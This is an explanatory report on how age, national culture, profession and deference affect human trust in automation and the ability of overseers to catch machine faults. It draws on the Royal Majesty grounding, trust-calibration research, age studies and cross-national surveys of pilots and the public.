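# How age, national culture, profession and deference to authority affect trust in automation and human oversight

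## Trust, reliance and the steps by which an overseer stops a fault

Human oversight of automation makes a person responsible for noticing and correcting the errors of a machine or program, such as an autopilot, a hospital alarm or an AI system that recommends a diagnosis. That person is the overseer, or the operator if they also run the system. Overseers differ in how much they trust their systems, and researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have linked part of the difference to age, national culture and occupation. Other research concerns deference, which is yielding to another party's judgement because of its standing rather than the evidence. An overseer who defers may notice a fault but not correct it.

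The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 illustrates how oversight can fail. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June. Less than an hour later, the cable to its GPS receiver's antenna separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's own speed and heading. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship drifted west of its track for about 33 hours while the electronic map on the bridge radar showed it on course. At about 22:25 on 10 June, with 1,509 people aboard, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

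*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the voyage. The officers plotted their hourly positions from GPS alone, although the bridge also had Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. The second officer, who had the watch, acknowledged the reports but took no action. When the master came to the bridge a little later, nobody told him about the lights. He asked twice that evening about a buoy the ship should have passed, and the officer said he had seen it although he had not, according to the trade magazine Professional Mariner in *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. Near the end of the voyage, according to the first part of the article, a lookout called out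 "blue and white water dead ahead", and the officer again took no action.

Employers put people in oversight posts because designers cannot foresee every state their system will get into. An overseer is most useful for catching faults that the system does not report, by drawing on evidence from outside it. The Royal Majesty's autopilot, for example, could not detect that its position data had gone bad, but a lookout could see the water. Overseers may not catch such faults reliably. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined cars, airliners and missile defences and concluded that a "human-in-the-loop", a person with the power to intervene, cannot prevent all accidents.

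### Trust, reliance and calibration

The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the watch officers' "overreliance" on automated features, which is different from too much trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because trust is an attitude, researchers measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system's output, or its silence, determine what one does, so researchers have to observe people to measure it.

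Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, following a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Some earlier definitions instead treat trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the state of having already done so. In Lee and See's account, whether trust leads to reliance depends on the operator's workload, confidence in their own skill, available time and the effort of switching the system on. A definition that equated trust with reliance would count an operator as trusting the autopilot even if she used it only because she was too busy to fly manually.

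A person can trust a system highly without relying on its output alone. Suppose a nurse has used the same infusion pump for five years without a failure. She trusts it and would say so on a questionnaire, but she still checks the dose on its screen against the prescription every time, because the check takes ten seconds and an overdose could kill. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may think little of a system and still have to rely on it.

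People's accounts of their own checking are also weak evidence. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with an error that had reached 17 miles by 22:25.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust can be well calibrated on average but too coarse to distinguish one function of the system from another, or to follow changes from one hour to the next. The second failing seems to fit the Royal Majesty well. An officer's high opinion of GPS was probably sound over a career at sea, but it was wrong for that voyage, and the map on his radar, which showed the ship on its track, gave him no reason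 to revise it.

Measuring calibration means putting trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales, which few studies do. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose a game to do this. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and may hand any share of the work to a robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. The share handed over measures reliance, and after every twenty pieces players report how far they trust the robot. Someone who gives 80% of the work to the 50% robot over-relies on it, whatever level of trust they report. The paper has no results yet, but its design shows what a proper test would have to record.

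### Over-reliance, automation bias and complacency

People can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, or reject useful automation, which they called disuse. Lee and See give an example of disuse in which paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. For systems that give advice, Raees and Papangelis apply the distinction to each case, defining over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate only if the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts accordingly.

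An overseer can fail this standard even when his trust is well calibrated. Suppose a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and its overseer accepts all 100 recommendations. He is right 90% of the time, and his trust may be well calibrated if he would put the system's accuracy at about nine in ten. But he has over-relied in all ten cases where the system was wrong, and he was hired to catch those errors. Trust scores cannot detect this over-reliance, and Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent evidence that such scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Their review found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices, so this literature offers little evidence about professional overseers.

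Automation bias is relying on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, when available evidence shows that the system is wrong. An overseer who has no means of discovering the error is not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction or output. The Royal Majesty's officers made both kinds. They made an error of omission when they left the ship's course uncorrected because the radar map showed it on its track. They made an error of commission at about 18:45, when the chief officer saw a radar target where the electronic map placed the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he reported to the master that the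 ship had passed the buoy and did not mention that he had not seen it.

Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that appears to be working. It overlaps with automation bias, and researchers distinguish the two differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested an aid that worked correctly many times and then failed. They associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. As Kahn and colleagues use the term, missing advice can also produce automation bias. It is simplest to use "complacency" for the failure to watch and "automation bias" for the decision that goes against the evidence. An overseer who never looks out of the window is complacent, while one who looks, sees surf and still steers by the screen shows automation bias. The word "complacency" suggests laziness, often unfairly.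 According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the lapse occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

If a group reports more trust in automation, it does not follow that the group misses more faults. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman first used a questionnaire to measure participants' "complacency potential", in effect their general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See compare this with findings that people with a high propensity to trust others are no more gullible than anyone else and predict better who will prove trustworthy. They suggest investigating whether trusting people adjust more readily to what they observe, and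 one condition of one experiment is too little evidence to conclude much more.

### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) drew on 127 experimental studies to build a model of trust in automation that includes group differences. The model divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation before using a particular system, and it changes little over time. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as the task, the risk and the person's current workload. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or others like it.

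Age and nationality belong mainly to the dispositional layer of trust. Goroza and colleagues list that layer's four sources in the model as culture, age, gender and personality. Neither age nor nationality fits there completely, because people of different ages have also grown up with different machines, so some of the difference between them is learned trust, and nationality is a rough guide to the norms a person has absorbed.

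Profession is not one of the four sources, but Lee and See treat it as a kind of culture because members of an occupation share training and long experience, much as people in a nation share schooling and customs. Their example is a study by Riley (1996), in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. The pilots were also far more used to automation, so the difference may reflect learned trust. Profession also determines which tasks a person does and under what pressure, which are part of the situational layer. Because occupation involves all three layers of trust, a difference between, say, nurses and engineers is hard to interpret.

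The layers also suggest that differences between groups, such as nationalities, should be largest when overseers first use a system. Lee and See report that in relations between people, predisposition to trust matters most while a situation is ambiguous and matters less as the parties get to know each other. The same may be true of automation. Testing this requires measuring general propensity to trust separately from trust in a particular system. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues use one questionnaire for general propensity, which participants answer once at the start, and another for trust in the particular system, which they answer repeatedly.

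### Four steps from fault to correction

Trust explains only part of oversight. The second officer's silence towards the master, for example, was not an opinion about GPS. Stopping a fault requires four steps. First, the overseer must notice that something is wrong. Second, they must judge that the error lies in the system rather than in their own eyes or another instrument. Third, they must say or do something that questions the system's output or a superior's acceptance of it. Fourth, whoever has the power to act must heed the challenge. This division was devised for this report and is not based on a published model.

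The steps multiply. Write N for noticing, J for judging, C for challenging and H for heeding, and read the upright bar as "given that". The chance of stopping a fault is then

P(stopped) = P(N) × P(J | N) × P(C | N and J) × P(H | N, J and C).

In a made-up example, an overseer has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of four steps. Of 1,000 faults, the overseer notices 900, judges the system wrong in 810, challenges it in 729 and is heeded in about 656, which stops about 66% of the faults. If the chance of challenging falls to 0.5 and the other chances stay the same, the overseer challenges the system 405 times and stops about 36% of the faults. Noticing every fault would then raise that share only to about 41%.

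Each figure is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.5 is the share of faults that the overseer challenges, out of those already noticed and attributed to the system. A survey asking staff whether they would speak up does not measure this, because many of them have never faced the choice. Changing one figure can also change the others. An overseer who challenges every output will let few faults pass in silence, but colleagues may stop listening, which would lower the last figure.

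Trust mainly affects the first two steps. It influences how often the overseer looks, and whether he believes the screen or the window when they differ. Deference to people mainly affects the last two, where a steep authority gradient (a wide difference in perceived standing between two colleagues) makes it harder for the junior to object. Deference may also affect noticing, since Chien and colleagues expect people in societies with high power distance, where the less powerful accept and expect inequality, to monitor authority figures less closely.

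On the Royal Majesty, the lookouts noticed the lights and the water and reported both. Their reports went no further than the second officer, who either never judged the GPS to be wrong or did not act on that judgement. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB blamed his failure to respond to several cues, along with poor training by the cruise line and faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures. The finding does not mention rank, so the case does not prove that deference kept anyone quiet. It shows that a fault can go uncorrected when one person notices the signs but the person who must judge them sets them aside.

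A person with full control may complete the last two steps in one action, as when a driver takes the wheel back from a driving aid. Many experiments give participants the same kind of control. In the judge-advisor design that Raees and Papangelis describe, a participant receives advice from an AI system and makes the final decision. Because the participant has no superior to contradict or colleague to persuade, the experiment can measure noticing and judging, but not whether the participant would have spoken up or whether anyone would have listened.

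## Age and trust in automated systems

A difference in trust between people of 25 and people of 70 can come from ageing, which changes memory and attention; from cohort, since people born around the same time grew up with the same technology; or from experience with the particular system, which people can gain at any age. Employers need to know which of these is the cause. If ageing makes people rely too heavily on automation, today's young overseers will eventually do so too, but a habit that comes from upbringing will fade as younger cohorts replace older ones. Inexperience is the easiest to correct, because employers can give people practice with the system.

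A study at a single date cannot separate the effects of ageing and birth cohort. Suppose trust rises by *a* points with each year of age and by *c* points with each later year of birth. Someone a year older was also born a year earlier, so the study measures only *a* − *c*. If trust rises by 0.02 points per year of age, ageing may explain all of it (*a* = 0.02, *c* = 0), cohort may explain all of it (*a* = 0, *c* = −0.02), or the two effects may partly cancel out. Repeating the study ten years later lets researchers compare 70-year-olds from different cohorts, but an event in the meantime, such as a well-publicised crash, may have changed everyone's trust.

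Experience is easier to measure, but age groups that differ in experience usually differ in other ways too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of moral judgement, 47 of the 56 younger participants (84%) had used a language model, an AI system that generates text, compared with 9 of the 74 older ones (12%). The younger group also scored higher on every cognitive test except vocabulary. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in AI. Age may make no difference, or inexperience may have lowered the older group's trust while something else raised it.

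Practice can narrow an age gap, at least in performance. Mayhorn, Lanzolla and colleagues (2005) found in *Personal Digital Assistants (PDAs) as Medication Reminding Tools* that older adults took longer to learn a handheld device and made more errors with it, but that the differences shrank over time.

### Over-reliance and working memory

Older adults in laboratory studies have often relied too much on imperfect automation. Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, conclude from earlier experiments that older adults tend to over-trust automation and that their performance suffers more when it makes mistakes. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, describe one such experiment, in which elderly users of a decision aid were less sensitive to its failures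 than younger users and lowered their trust less.

The usual explanation is that working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, declines with age. Rovira and colleagues describe three ways a smaller working memory could lead to over-reliance. Errors are harder to identify and diagnose, and past errors are harder to combine into an accurate picture of the system's reliability. Devising another course of action after noticing a failure also takes working memory, so someone who cannot think of an alternative in time may follow the system without trusting it.

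Attention may matter as much as memory, because people become complacent about automation mainly when several tasks compete for their attention. Vincenzi and Mouloua (1998, 1999) had people track a target and manage fuel in a simulated flight while supervising an automated monitoring task. The older participants detected fewer of the automation's malfunctions. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands*, a study of the built-in information systems of six 2018 cars, similarly found that older drivers reported a higher workload while using the systems on the road and responded more slowly to test signals.

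A study could test the memory explanation by showing users a running list of the aid's past errors. If older users over-rely because they cannot remember how many errors the aid has made, the list should bring their reliance closer to that of younger users. But if the cause is that they never recognise the errors, the list should help only where someone else has marked the errors for them.

### Studies that point the other way

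Other experiments have found that older and younger adults use automation in much the same way, and some findings favour older adults. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, cite studies in which older adults were more likely to trust automation, but had better calibrated trust in decision aids and were less influenced by a picture of a human expert on the screen. They give one reference for each finding and describe the research as very limited, so these findings are little more than a reason not to assume that older people's trust is always worse calibrated.

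Pak et al. (2012), in *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance*, gave younger and older adults a decision aid with a few human-like features. The features mainly affected the younger adults' trust, but they changed how much both groups depended on the aid. A trust questionnaire alone would have suggested that the features had little effect on older adults, so behaviour needs to be measured too.

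### Two studies of faulty automation

Rovira and colleagues tested whether failures affect the trust of younger and older people differently. They recruited 86 younger adults, with a mean age of 28, through an online marketplace for paid tasks, and 52 older adults aged 65 to 87 who lived independently. Each participant read eight short stories about a self-driving car and rated from 1 to 7 how far they would trust it. The stories covered every combination of whether the car succeeded or failed, whether the trip was risky, and whether the driver had a physical impairment. In one story, a woman with a broken foot is riding home from the pharmacy when the car drives through a road closure, hits some cones and parks itself.

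Younger and older participants did not differ significantly in average trust (*p* = 0.16), but younger participants lowered their trust more when the car failed (*p* = 0.027). This is weak evidence of over-trust among older people. When the researchers looked at the failed cars alone, the gap between the age groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Riskier trips lowered trust about equally in both groups. The story also told participants that the car had failed, so the study measured how people revise their trust once they know of a fault, not whether they would have noticed it.

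Hensch and colleagues showed 19 younger participants (aged 23 to 38) and 17 elderly ones (aged 65 to 77) videos of an automated car approaching across a car park. Participants imagined that they wanted to walk across an empty parking space. A steady light in the windscreen meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would give way. In the first 18 trials the light always matched the car's movements. In 6 of the next 18 it did not, so participants might see the car signal that it would give way and then drive straight on.

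Mean trust on a seven-point scale rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after the faultless trials and fell to 4.04 after the faulty ones. Averaged over all three measurements, it was 5.17 among elderly participants and 4.29 among younger ones, a gap of more than one standard deviation. The elderly participants also felt safer. But the drop in trust after the faults did not differ significantly between the groups, so the elderly participants may have trusted the lights more throughout. Younger participants' ratings of the signals' usefulness did fall more sharply. With 36 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how trust changed. It also analysed only ratings, so its results cannot show who would have stepped in front of the car.

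Hoff and Bashir's model places age in the dispositional layer of trust, but the pedestrian study does not fit this well. The two age groups had almost identical scores for general propensity to trust automation (3.83 and 3.82 out of 5) and for interest in technology, yet they differed widely over this signal. The propensity scale had only three items and low reliability, so the mismatch is weak evidence at best. Older pedestrians may also have had a practical reason to value the lights, if the lights made up for weaker eyesight or slower reactions.

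### Wary before use, over-reliant in use

In surveys, by contrast, older people are warier of self-driving cars than younger people. In US surveys from 2015 and 2016 that Rovira and colleagues cite, 41% of older adults said they would be very concerned about riding in self-driving cars if no other vehicles were available, compared with 21% of younger adults. Between 2015 and 2016, the share who preferred to have no self-driving at all rose from 50% to 56% among older adults and from 35% to 41% among younger adults. The six-point rise in both groups was too quick for ageing or cohort replacement to explain, and the gap between them stayed at 15 points.

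The pattern extends beyond cars. *Remotely seeing is believing* (Jin, Xiao and Hyde, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 144 samples in which older people were modestly less accepting of technology, largely because they found it harder to use. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which teachers were more likely than their students to say they would check a generative AI system's output. But teachers differ from students in occupation as well as age, and may check facts by habit.

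The surveys conflict with the laboratory results partly because they cover different machines. Rovira and colleagues suggest that older adults over-trust moderate automation in transport, such as driver assistance, and distrust full self-driving, which almost nobody in those surveys had used. They also cite *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017), which compared four kinds of automation and found that older adults trusted transport automation more than any other kind, and more than younger adults did. Older adults may value automation that helps them drive because losing the ability to drive threatens their independence.

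The same person can also be wary of a machine before using it and over-rely on it afterwards. Suppose an older user expects an aid to be right 6 times in 10, and gives that expectation as much weight as ten real cases. The aid then gets 32 of 40 cases right, or 80%, but she recognises only two of the eight errors and counts the other six as successes. With 44 apparent successes in 50 cases, she overestimates the aid's reliability at 88%. A younger user who began by expecting 8 in 10 and recognised every error would estimate it at 80%.

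The example depends on the user failing to recognise errors. If she only forgot successes and errors alike, she would stay close to her original wariness. So if the working-memory account explains over-reliance among people who began as sceptics, they must mostly have trouble recognising errors or finding an alternative to the aid's advice, and less trouble adding up the errors they have noticed.

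### Age and trust in language models

In a study by Cohn and colleagues, 1,485 American adults rated a simulated language model. Participants submitted 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and saw scripted answers. Some also heard a synthetic voice read the answers, and the system called itself either "I" or "the system". The researchers wanted to know whether the voice and the word "I" lead people to attribute human qualities to the system (anthropomorphise it), and whether this varies with age.

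Generation Z (aged 18 to 26) trusted the system least. Their odds of giving a higher trustworthiness rating were 0.64 times the average across the four generations, while those of Generation X (43 to 57) were 1.24 times the average. Millennials (27 to 42) and baby boomers (58 to 77) did not differ significantly from the average, so trust did not simply rise or fall with age. Boomers saw the system as more human-like than average but, like Generation Z, rated its answers as less accurate than average. The voice raised accuracy ratings in all age groups alike.

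Older participants were more likely to say they would verify answers about health and medication, and less likely to say so about cooking, travel and careers. People over 60 often take several medicines, so they may have more to lose from a wrong answer about one. Averaging trust across topics would hide this difference.

Cohn and colleagues tried to separate the effects of cohort and ageing by testing whether generation or age in years better fitted the ratings. Generation fitted the ratings of overall trustworthiness slightly better. But at any one time each generation is also an age band, so this result shows that trust does not change linearly with age, but it cannot show that upbringing caused the differences. The researchers suggest that young adults' greater exposure to AI has alerted them to its mistakes, which would be an effect of experience, but they did not measure how much each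 participant had used AI. The age bands suggest that the ratings were collected around 2023, probably before much of the public's present experience with language models. Every scripted answer was accurate, so the study shows who doubted correct information but not who would have accepted a false answer.

### From volunteers to working overseers

These studies provide little evidence about people later in their careers. Hensch and colleagues compared adults under 41 with adults over 64, which leaves out the ages at which many senior staff supervise automated systems. The older group in the self-driving study also began at 65. Only Cohn and colleagues sampled the middle years systematically, and their group aged 43 to 57 was more trusting than average, which could not have been predicted by interpolating between students and pensioners.

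Volunteers also differ from working overseers of the same age, which could bias the results in either direction. People who sign up for research may be unusually fit. The older participants in the self-driving study travelled further from home than the younger ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A working overseer has training, colleagues and responsibility for the outcome, and an older one may have learned from long service how the system tends to fail. Pak et al. recount an argument that researchers should study each mode of transport separately, because pilots train more than drivers do and drivers have less time to react. Results from a pedestrian in a car park may likewise not apply to a controller in a power station.

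None of the experiments described here tested older professionals on a system they were trained to supervise. Such a test would need staff of different ages doing the same job, faults planted among normal cases, and separate measures of working memory and of time spent with the system. Separate measures matter because, as Rovira and colleagues note, people become less alike as they age. Two 60-year-old overseers may differ more in working memory than the average 60-year-old differs from the average 40-year-old. Even if weak working memory does make people miss faults, age would be a poor way to identify who has it, and there may also be legal limits on treating staff differently by age.

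## What surveys show about national culture and trust in automation

Nationality, much like age, is easy for an employer to record but does not itself make people trust a machine. If nationality matters, it must be because it goes along with something that does affect trust, such as an upbringing that teaches people not to contradict a superior. Researchers have therefore scored national cultures and looked for a link between the scores and trust. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires answered by airline pilots in the 1990s and by the general public in the past few years.

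### How researchers score a culture

Many of these studies use dimensions that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede derived from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. They include power distance, individualism and uncertainty avoidance. Power distance is how far less powerful people accept inequality. Individualism is how far people judge a situation by what they personally gain or lose, rather than putting the harmony of their family or working group first. Uncertainty avoidance is how far people feel threatened by ambiguous situations and prefer clear rules.

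A country's score comes from averages. In the 2013 version of Hofstede's questionnaire, people answer each question on a scale from 1 to 5, and the power distance score is

PD = 35(*m*₁ − *m*₂) + 25(*m*₃ − *m*₄) + *C*.

The first two terms are the country's mean answers on how important it is to have a boss who consults you (*m*₁) and a boss you can respect (*m*₂), where 5 means very little importance. The third is the mean answer on how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, where 5 means always. The fourth is the mean answer on whether firms should never give a subordinate two bosses, where 5 means strong disagreement. *C* is a constant that shifts the scores into a range of roughly 0 to 100.

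If *m*₁ rises by 0.2, the country's score rises by 7 points. Because *C* is arbitrary, only differences between groups' scores are meaningful. Every term is a group average, so the formula can't be used to score individuals.

The psychologists Leung and Cohen (2011) instead divide cultures into three types according to what gives a person worth. In a dignity culture, everyone has an inborn worth that others cannot take away. In a face culture, worth depends on how well others think a person fills their place in a stable hierarchy, so contradicting someone in public can make both people lose face. In an honour culture, people have to claim and defend respect because the hierarchy is unstable and the law protects them poorly. Researchers usually assign North America and northern Europe to the first type, East Asia to the second, and the Middle East, the Mediterranean and Latin America to the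 third.

This division separates some countries that are close together on Hofstede's dimensions. Taiwan and Turkey both have higher power distance and lower individualism than the United States, but Taiwan is a face culture and Turkey is an honour culture. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016) surveyed people in all three countries for *Relation between trust attitudes towards automation, Hofstede's cultural dimensions and big five*. But with only one country of each type, a study cannot separate the effect of honour from the effect of anything else particular to Turkey.

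### What airline pilots said about automation

In *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation*, Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt (1997) surveyed 5,879 airline pilots in 12 nations. The range of agreement with the survey's statements about automation was about four times as wide across nations as across airlines within a nation. This suggests that nationality matters more than employer, but a range also tends to widen when more groups are compared. Even if nations differed no more than airlines do, 12 nations would on average span nearly three times the range of two airlines. The fourfold ratio is weaker evidence if most nations in the comparison had only two or three airlines.

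Merritt (2000), in *Culture in the Cockpit*, tested whether Hofstede's dimensions apply to pilots, using answers from 9,400 pilots in 19 countries. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, report from the same research programme that power distance and individualism reappeared, but uncertainty avoidance did so only after the researchers redefined it as a belief in written procedures and in not breaking rules. Chan and Harris (2019) report in *Third-Culture Kid Pilots and Multi-Cultural Identity Effects on Pilots' Attitudes* that Merritt also found that pilots had higher power distance scores than Hofstede's original respondents and varied less from country to country.

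Helmreich and colleagues found that pilots from countries with high power distance liked automation more and were more likely to say they used it under all circumstances. Pilots in Brazil, Mexico and Korea were the most favourable to automation, and those in Switzerland, Norway and Sweden were the least favourable. Helmreich and colleagues conjecture that in some cultures pilots treat the computer as a senior crew member whom nobody should question.

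Seventeen countries appear in both the power distance chart and the automation chart, and their rankings on the two correlate at about 0.76 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the ten countries with the lowest power distance are also the ten least favourable to automation. They are Australia, Denmark, Germany, Italy, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Among those ten, the correlation is only about 0.18, and among the other seven it is close to zero.

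The samples of ten and seven countries are too small to rule out a link within each group. But nearly all the visible association comes from the gap between the two groups, which differed in more than power distance in the 1990s. National wealth, the age of the airlines' fleets or the language of the questionnaire might explain the gap equally well.

Individualism may also explain the national differences. Chan and Harris cite an earlier argument by Helmreich and Merritt that individualistic pilots dislike automation because it takes away their autonomy. Individualism tends to be low where power distance is high, so it is hard to separate the two explanations using country averages. Chan and Harris also point out that this earlier research covered 36 airlines and 13 types of aircraft, so some apparently national differences may reflect the airline or the type of aircraft. The small range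 across airlines within a nation is evidence against the airline being the main explanation, but it does not rule out national differences in equipment or regulation.

### Trust in AI among the general public

In a much larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI. Fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The researchers measured trust by asking how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output and share information with it, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude in Lee and See's sense.

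In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The following figures from Gillespie and colleagues show how far individual countries depart from a simple East-West divide.

| Country | Trust in AI (out of 7) | Adequacy of current safeguards (out of 7) | Perceived risks (out of 5) | Has AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 71% |
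| India | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 64% |
| China | 5.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 64% |
| Norway | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 42% |
| South Korea | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 36% |
| United States | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 28% |
| Japan | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 21% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 31% |

The pattern among pilots appears only weakly in this survey. Across the 16 countries in both the survey and the pilots' power distance chart, the two rankings correlate at about 0.34. Norwegian and Swiss pilots were among the least favourable to automation, yet people in Norway (4.4) and Switzerland (4.1) trust AI more than people in most other advanced economies. The surveys are decades apart and cover different people and machines, so the weak correlation does not refute the earlier finding about pilots, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a country has one general level of trust in machines.

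*A Machine Learning Model for Understanding Trust in AI* (2024), a seminar abstract from Peking University's business school, argues that power distance helps explain why trust in AI differs between countries. It describes an international survey in which Japan and Korea were the least open to AI, the United States and Australia had moderate trust, and China had the most. The researcher trained a neural network to predict each country's trust from 554 values held by 153,828 people. Respect for authority was the best predictor, and four further studies linked power distance to greater trust in AI.

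The large number of people in that analysis makes it look stronger than it is. The network predicted one trust score per country from 554 values, which is more than twice the number of countries in the world. Several values could therefore have predicted trust about equally well, and the top one may not be a cause. The four further studies are better evidence because some of them were experiments, but the abstract gives no details of them.

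Korea's position also depends on the survey. Gillespie and colleagues placed it in the middle of their ranking, above the United States and Australia. Openness to innovation may differ from willingness to trust, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people.

Power distance can explain some of the variation within East Asia. Hofstede's scores are 80 for China, 60 for South Korea and 54 for Japan, and trust in AI follows the same order. But the United States scores only 40, and trust in AI is slightly higher there than in Japan. Japan's position is also recent, since the share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024, while Korea's average did not change. Values that change over generations cannot account for such a rapid fall.

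Other explanations fit the high scores at least as well. Gillespie and colleagues single out Nigeria, India, Egypt, China, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for their high trust, and these are the only six countries where people rated current laws and safeguards above 5 out of 7. People in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced ones to use AI regularly (80% against 58%) and to have had training in it (50% against 32%). They may trust AI because they have found it useful and think their government controls it. Causation could also run the other way, since people who trust AI are more likely to try it.

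### McSweeney's critique and Hofstede's reply

In 2002 the accounting scholar Brendan McSweeney published a general critique of Hofstede's country scores. He objected that surveys are a poor way to measure culture, that employees of one company cannot represent a nation, and that the data were old. He also accused Hofstede of treating national culture as the only cause of how people in a country behave.

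Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that he had measured differences between nations and had not tried to describe whole populations. IBM's staff did similar jobs in every country, so any peculiarity they shared would cancel out when he compared countries. This is a good argument if the peculiarity was the same everywhere. It may not have been, because a job with an American computer firm was probably more unusual in a poor country than in a rich one.

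Hofstede put more weight on outside evidence. He had given some of the same questions, all in English, to 362 managers from about 30 countries at a Swiss business school. The main national differences reappeared, so translation could not have produced them. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and other data. He also cited four large replications, one with airline pilots, but conceded that different replications confirm different dimensions. *The ecological fallacy in national culture research* lists a 2001 article by Spector, Cooper and Sparks among the criticisms because the article reports replications that failed to support the models.

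Hofstede's scores correlate with outside measures, including national income per head and income inequality. This shows that the scores measure something real about countries, but it also makes them harder to use to explain trust. If power distance correlates with income, and people in emerging economies trust AI more, then power distance will correlate with trust even if deference has no effect on it. Hofstede accepted that his correlations did not establish causes, and he described the dimensions as constructs that researchers should drop once they stop explaining and predicting behaviour. By that standard, power distance remains unproven as a predictor of trust in automation.

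### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere

National averages can also differ because people answer questionnaires differently. People in some countries may agree more readily with any statement, which would raise their trust scores even if they were no more trusting. But this habit should also raise their scores for perceived risk. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, China combines high trust with the joint lowest perceived risk of the 47 countries, so the habit is unlikely to explain its high trust score.

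Chan and Harris mention the opposite habit, Asian respondents' tendency to overuse the middle of a scale out of modesty. This would narrow differences, but it could not produce Japan's low trust. Japan's average of 3.5 is below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, so a preference for the middle would have raised it.

Survey results also depend on who answers. In India, 87% of the respondents had a university degree. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. But people who answer online surveys in emerging economies also tend to be more urban and affluent than their compatriots, and the researchers did not adjust for this.

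It is harder to establish whether the questions mean the same thing in each country. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation*, report that their trust questionnaire was reliable in American, German, Taiwanese and Turkish samples. This means it gave consistent results within each country, but that does not make scores comparable between countries, just as a reading of 30 means different temperatures on Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers.

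Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025), in *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, directly tested whether scores on the scale can be compared across countries. They showed 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia a two-minute video about facial recognition and asked them to rate the technology's competence, benevolence, risks and legal safeguards, and their trust in it. The researchers first made sure that every country had the same items and procedure. They then tested whether the items combined into each score in the same way in every country. The third step, comparing the countries' average scores, is valid only if they do.

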